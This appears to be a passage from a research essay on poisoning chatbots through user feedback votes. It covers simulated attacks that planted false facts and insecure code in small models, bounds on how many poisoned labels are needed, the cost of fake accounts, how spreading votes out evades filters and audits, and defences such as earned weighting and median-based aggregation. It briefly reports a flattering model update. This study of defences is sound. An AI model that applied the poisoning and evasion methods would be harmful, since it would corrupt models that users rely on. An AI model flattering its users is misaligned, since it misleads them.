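In the attack that Hillel and colleagues studied, one user writes prompts that lead the model to produce a false statement some of the time, and votes for that statement whenever it appears. The researchers simulated these votes rather than attacking a live service. They mixed the votes with ordinary feedback and trained Zephyr-7B, which is far smaller than today's leading chatbots. They cross-checked the results with another small model, Qwen 2.5-7B.

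| What the attacker promoted | How the researchers tested it | False votes | Ordinary feedback | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | Multiple choice | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts |
| False financial news | Multiple choice | 200 | 1,800 | 34% | 81% |
| False financial news | Multiple choice | 100 | 10,000 | 34% | 73% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended requests | 200 | 1,800 | Not stated | 60% |
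| False facts | Open-ended questions | 5,000 | 5,000 | Not stated | 16% |

The multiple-choice questions had two options, so a model that guessed would choose the false one half the time. A result of 51% therefore means that the model no longer favoured the truth, but doesn't show that it would state the falsehood without being offered it as an option. When the researchers asked open-ended questions about the false facts, the smaller amounts of poisoned feedback had no visible effect. With DPO, the effects were much smaller than with KTO, at 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers.

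The insecure code is more worrying because the model produced it in response to ordinary requests. The code connected to a financial service without checking the server's identity, which would let an eavesdropper intercept the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to increase how often a model does something it can already do than to make it contradict facts it has learned.

Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who relied on such tests would not notice the attack.

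The number of false votes mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers think this is because the false votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary votes are mostly about other subjects and do little to counteract them. They tested at most 10,000 ordinary examples, so it is uncertain whether 100 false votes would still be enough among millions.

### How many votes an attack needs

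Theoretical work gives a wide range of estimates. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who adds invented preference pairs to impose a complete target policy, meaning a chosen probability for every possible answer to every prompt. For RLHF on single answers, they prove that the attacker never needs more than about

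(λw² + 2nw) / 0.278

pairs. Here n is the number of clean pairs, w measures how large the reward model's parameters must be to produce the target policy, and λ is a training setting that discourages large parameters. If w and λ are both 1, the attacker might need about seven poisoned pairs for every clean one.

This is an upper bound, so a better attack may need far fewer pairs. For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound, but it shrinks as the clean dataset grows and eventually doesn't rule out even a very small attack. So their results don't show that a large dataset protects a model.

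Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who reverses existing labels instead. They prove that in a simple version of DPO, reversing a given label shifts the training signal by the same amount whatever the model has learned so far. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 80%, the correct label pushes the model towards that choice with a strength of 0.2, and the reversed label pushes it away with a strength of 0.8, a difference of 1. At 60%, the strengths are 0.4 and 0.6, and the difference is still 1. The attacker can therefore calculate each label's effect in advance and look for a small set whose effects add up to the desired change.

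On real preference data, Yang and colleagues' algorithms produced almost exactly the target policy by reversing seven labels out of 50, and ten out of 401. But the researchers had chosen the targets by reversing that many labels themselves, so they knew a small attack existed. Their attacker can also see the whole dataset and change anyone's labels.

They prove a limit on small attacks too. If reversing one label can push the model by at most B, then reversing K labels can push it by at most

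B × √(K + μK(K − 1))

where μ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the labels' effects can line up. If the effects are unrelated, μ is 0, and 100 reversed labels push no harder than ten that all point the same way. If they can line up perfectly, μ is 1, and the limit is ten times higher. A user who writes their own prompts can make every vote point the same way.

| | What the attacker can do | Goal | Amount |
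|---|---|---|---|
| Nika and colleagues | Add any preference pairs | A complete policy | Up to about seven pairs per clean pair in the example above |
| Yang and colleagues | See all the data and reverse any label | A complete policy known to be within reach | 7 of 50, or 10 of 401 |
| Hillel and colleagues | Write prompts and vote on the answers | One false claim or bad habit | 100 to 200 votes, or thousands for false facts in open-ended answers |

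The estimates differ mainly because these attackers have different goals and powers. The third row is the most relevant to a public chatbot, because its users cannot see or edit other people's feedback and may want to change only one thing.

### What patience costs and buys

The smallest number of false votes for which Hillel and colleagues report a statistically significant effect is 100. Five accounts like the one in the example, which casts 20 false votes, would reach that number. At the labour and phone verification costs assumed earlier, a new account that casts 20 false votes costs about $1.90, and one that first casts 200 honest votes over 50 weeks costs about $18.60. Building trust first is therefore cheaper only if a newcomer's vote counts for less than about a tenth as much as an established user's.

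Five accounts that build trust before attacking cost about $93. An attack that needed 5,000 votes would require 250 accounts and cost about $4,650. That is a small price for influence over a model with millions of users, if the results from small models carry over to it.

A filter based on disagreement rates would probably miss the attack. Only 9.1% of each account's votes are false, and with 10,000 ordinary votes, the 100 false ones make up about 1% of the total. Honest people disagree far more often than that, as the BlenderBot feedback showed.

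Checking what the votes are about is more promising. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends watching for sharp surges of positive feedback on niche claims, but warns that manipulation is harder to detect when it is spread across many users and a long time. An attacker could avoid a surge by casting the 100 votes at two a week.

Spreading the false votes out might weaken the attack, however. With one major update every ten weeks, roughly OpenAI's pace in 2025, each update would include only about 20 of them. With an update every five hours, most would include none. Hillel and colleagues put all the false votes into a single training run, so their results do not show whether the effects of smaller batches accumulate. That depends partly on how well an attack's effect survives later changes, such as further training on clean data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language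 Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) calls this persistence. Attackers may do best to build their records slowly and then vote all at once, but this would create a surge that an audit can find.

### Whether voters can earn influence

The Influence Limiter gives raters more influence when their ratings improve its predictions. To apply the same idea to a language model, a developer would need to know how each person's votes changed the model and whether the change was good.

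Retraining a model without one user's votes would show the effect of those votes, but this takes far more computation for a language model than for a message filter. Han and colleagues used 256 high-end processors for one to two days per training run, or at least 6,000 processor-hours. Testing 10,000 users one at a time would take more than 60 million processor-hours. For simple models, Yang's result also lets a defender calculate each label's effect in advance instead of retraining, but in larger models that effect generally changes as the model learns.

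Live tests are too noisy to measure one person's effect. In Meta's test, each version of the chatbot answered about a million prompts. The more lightly trained version received 9.7% more hearts, but given the margin of error, the increase could have been anywhere from less than 1% to almost 19%. A test of that size can barely detect the effect of retraining the whole model, so it cannot detect the effect of a few votes.

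A developer also needs to know the correct answer to score users' votes. Some false claims are easy to check, but an answer's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is true. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was bad at telling factual answers from false ones. Cursor measures progress partly by whether the model's edits stay in users' code. This is closer to a real outcome, but insecure code can work normally and stay there for years.

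Cursor usually learns within an hour how a user responds to an edit, but the user may not discover a security flaw for months, if ever. By then the company could have released hundreds of new versions. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as coding agents take on longer tasks.

Finally, a good record on one subject may be weak evidence about another. Hearts at Meta clustered in areas such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who votes honestly on poems for a year has not shown that they will vote honestly on financial news. The developer could keep a separate record for each subject, but most of these records would be almost empty. At one heart per thousand messages, a person who exchanges 20 messages a day with the chatbot gives about seven hearts a year.

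*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes weighting feedback from unvetted users by its quality, estimated partly from known differences in performance between models. An attacker might earn a high weight by preferring the better model's answers on every subject except the one they want to poison.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose a rule that comes closer to earned influence. They write that developers currently just average their labellers' feedback. In their scheme, each labeller states how likely it is that one answer is better than another, and the system later learns which one customers preferred. It then updates the labeller's weight:

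new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

Scoring estimates by their squared error rewards honesty. Someone who believes an answer has a 70% chance of being preferred can expect a squared error of 0.21 if they report 70%, and 0.30 if they claim to be certain.

The proof that labellers do best by being honest assumes that they want as much weight as possible over the whole period. The example account's owner wants to use that weight for a single attack. With 100 labellers and 100 weekly rounds, Hao and Duan would set α at about 0.2. The account makes no errors for 50 weeks, while an equally confident volunteer who is wrong one time in ten loses about 2% of their weight each week. By week 51, the account has 2.8 times the volunteer's weight. After a week of only false labels, it still has 2.3 times as much.

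### Honest minorities

Filters that reward agreement also penalise honest people with unusual needs or views. Suppose most of a chatbot's users live in the United States and one in twenty lives in India. The users in India vote like everyone else on most answers, but vote down answers that assume American holidays, prices or measurements. If they disagree with the majority on 15% of answers, any cut-off strict enough to exclude the example account, which disagrees on 9.1%, will exclude them too.

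Patterns in the votes may not distinguish these users from a group of fake accounts, because both would disagree on particular subjects, always in the same direction, and vote alike. Once the filter has removed these users' votes, the next version of the chatbot will probably suit them less well, so they will disagree with it more often.

A gradual weighting rule has a similar effect. Suppose the Indian users' votes differ from what most customers prefer 15% of the time, and everyone else's differ 5% of the time. Under Hao and Duan's rule, with the same settings, an Indian user's vote would count about an eighth as much as anyone else's after 100 rounds. Hao and Duan tested the rule on randomly generated preferences, which contain no minority with consistent views of its own.

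The majority can also be wrong. Before OpenAI released its flattering update, the users who tried it seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company followed the users and later called this the wrong decision. A filter based on agreement would have reduced the influence of anyone who voted against the flattery.

Separate models could reduce the conflict. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Cursor's model for particular organisations or types of work. A minority with its own version would no longer be outvoted, and an attacker's votes would affect fewer people. However, an attacker who joined a small group would have fewer honest votes to outweigh.

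### Voting rules that make lying less useful

A developer can also try to combine votes in a way that gives nobody a reason to lie, instead of judging users by their past behaviour. Economists call such a rule strategyproof. Standard preference learning is not strategyproof. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that when people's preferences differ for reasons missing from the model's data, the training works like a Borda count, an election in which a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. Voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, even if they like that rival.

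Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a small example of how a labeller can gain by lying. Two labellers must choose between two policies. Policy A is worth 0.5 to each of them, and policy B is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. If both are honest, a system that maximises average benefit chooses A. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike a feature that A has and B lacks, the system chooses B. The first labeller then gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

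A single strategic labeller can provably make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. With k labellers, any fully strategyproof method, meaning one in which no labeller can gain by misreporting their preferences, can in the worst case produce a policy only 1/k as good for the group as the best one. The proof of this second result uses a classic theorem about elections, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular labeller or always choose between the same two options.

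Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates how much each labeller values each feature of an answer, such as brevity or formality, and takes the median for each feature. Suppose five labellers rate the ideal level of formality at 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9. If the last labeller claims 100 instead of 9, the average rises from 5.2 to 23.4, but the median stays at 5. The method also allows for uncertainty by choosing the policy with the best worst-case result.

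The most that a labeller can gain by lying is on the order of √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each labeller makes. Making four times as many comparisons halves the gain. These limits also depend on how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. The resulting policy can fall short of the best one by an amount on the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

With ten features and 100 labellers, and ignoring constants, the second term falls to 0.1 only after each labeller has made ten million comparisons. This is a bound, not a forecast, but it provides no useful guarantee when users give only seven hearts a year.

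The method also assumes that the developer chooses which answers people compare. The attacker in Hillel and colleagues' experiments wrote the prompts, so the guarantee does not cover that attack. A strategyproof rule also does not stop someone who wants the model to be wrong, because a vote for a falsehood is an honest report of what they want. The median still limits how far a few such people can move the model, but it can also discard the votes of honest minorities, as it discarded rare but honest updates in federated learning.

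Other designs avoid the median. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) lists several that use payments to make honesty worthwhile, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines older voting rules, including random dictatorship, in which the system picks one participant at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody can gain by lying, because a participant's vote matters only if the system picks them, and it then gives them exactly what they asked for. An attacker with five of a million accounts would have a one in 200,000 chance of being picked, but whoever was picked, the model would follow only that person's preferences.
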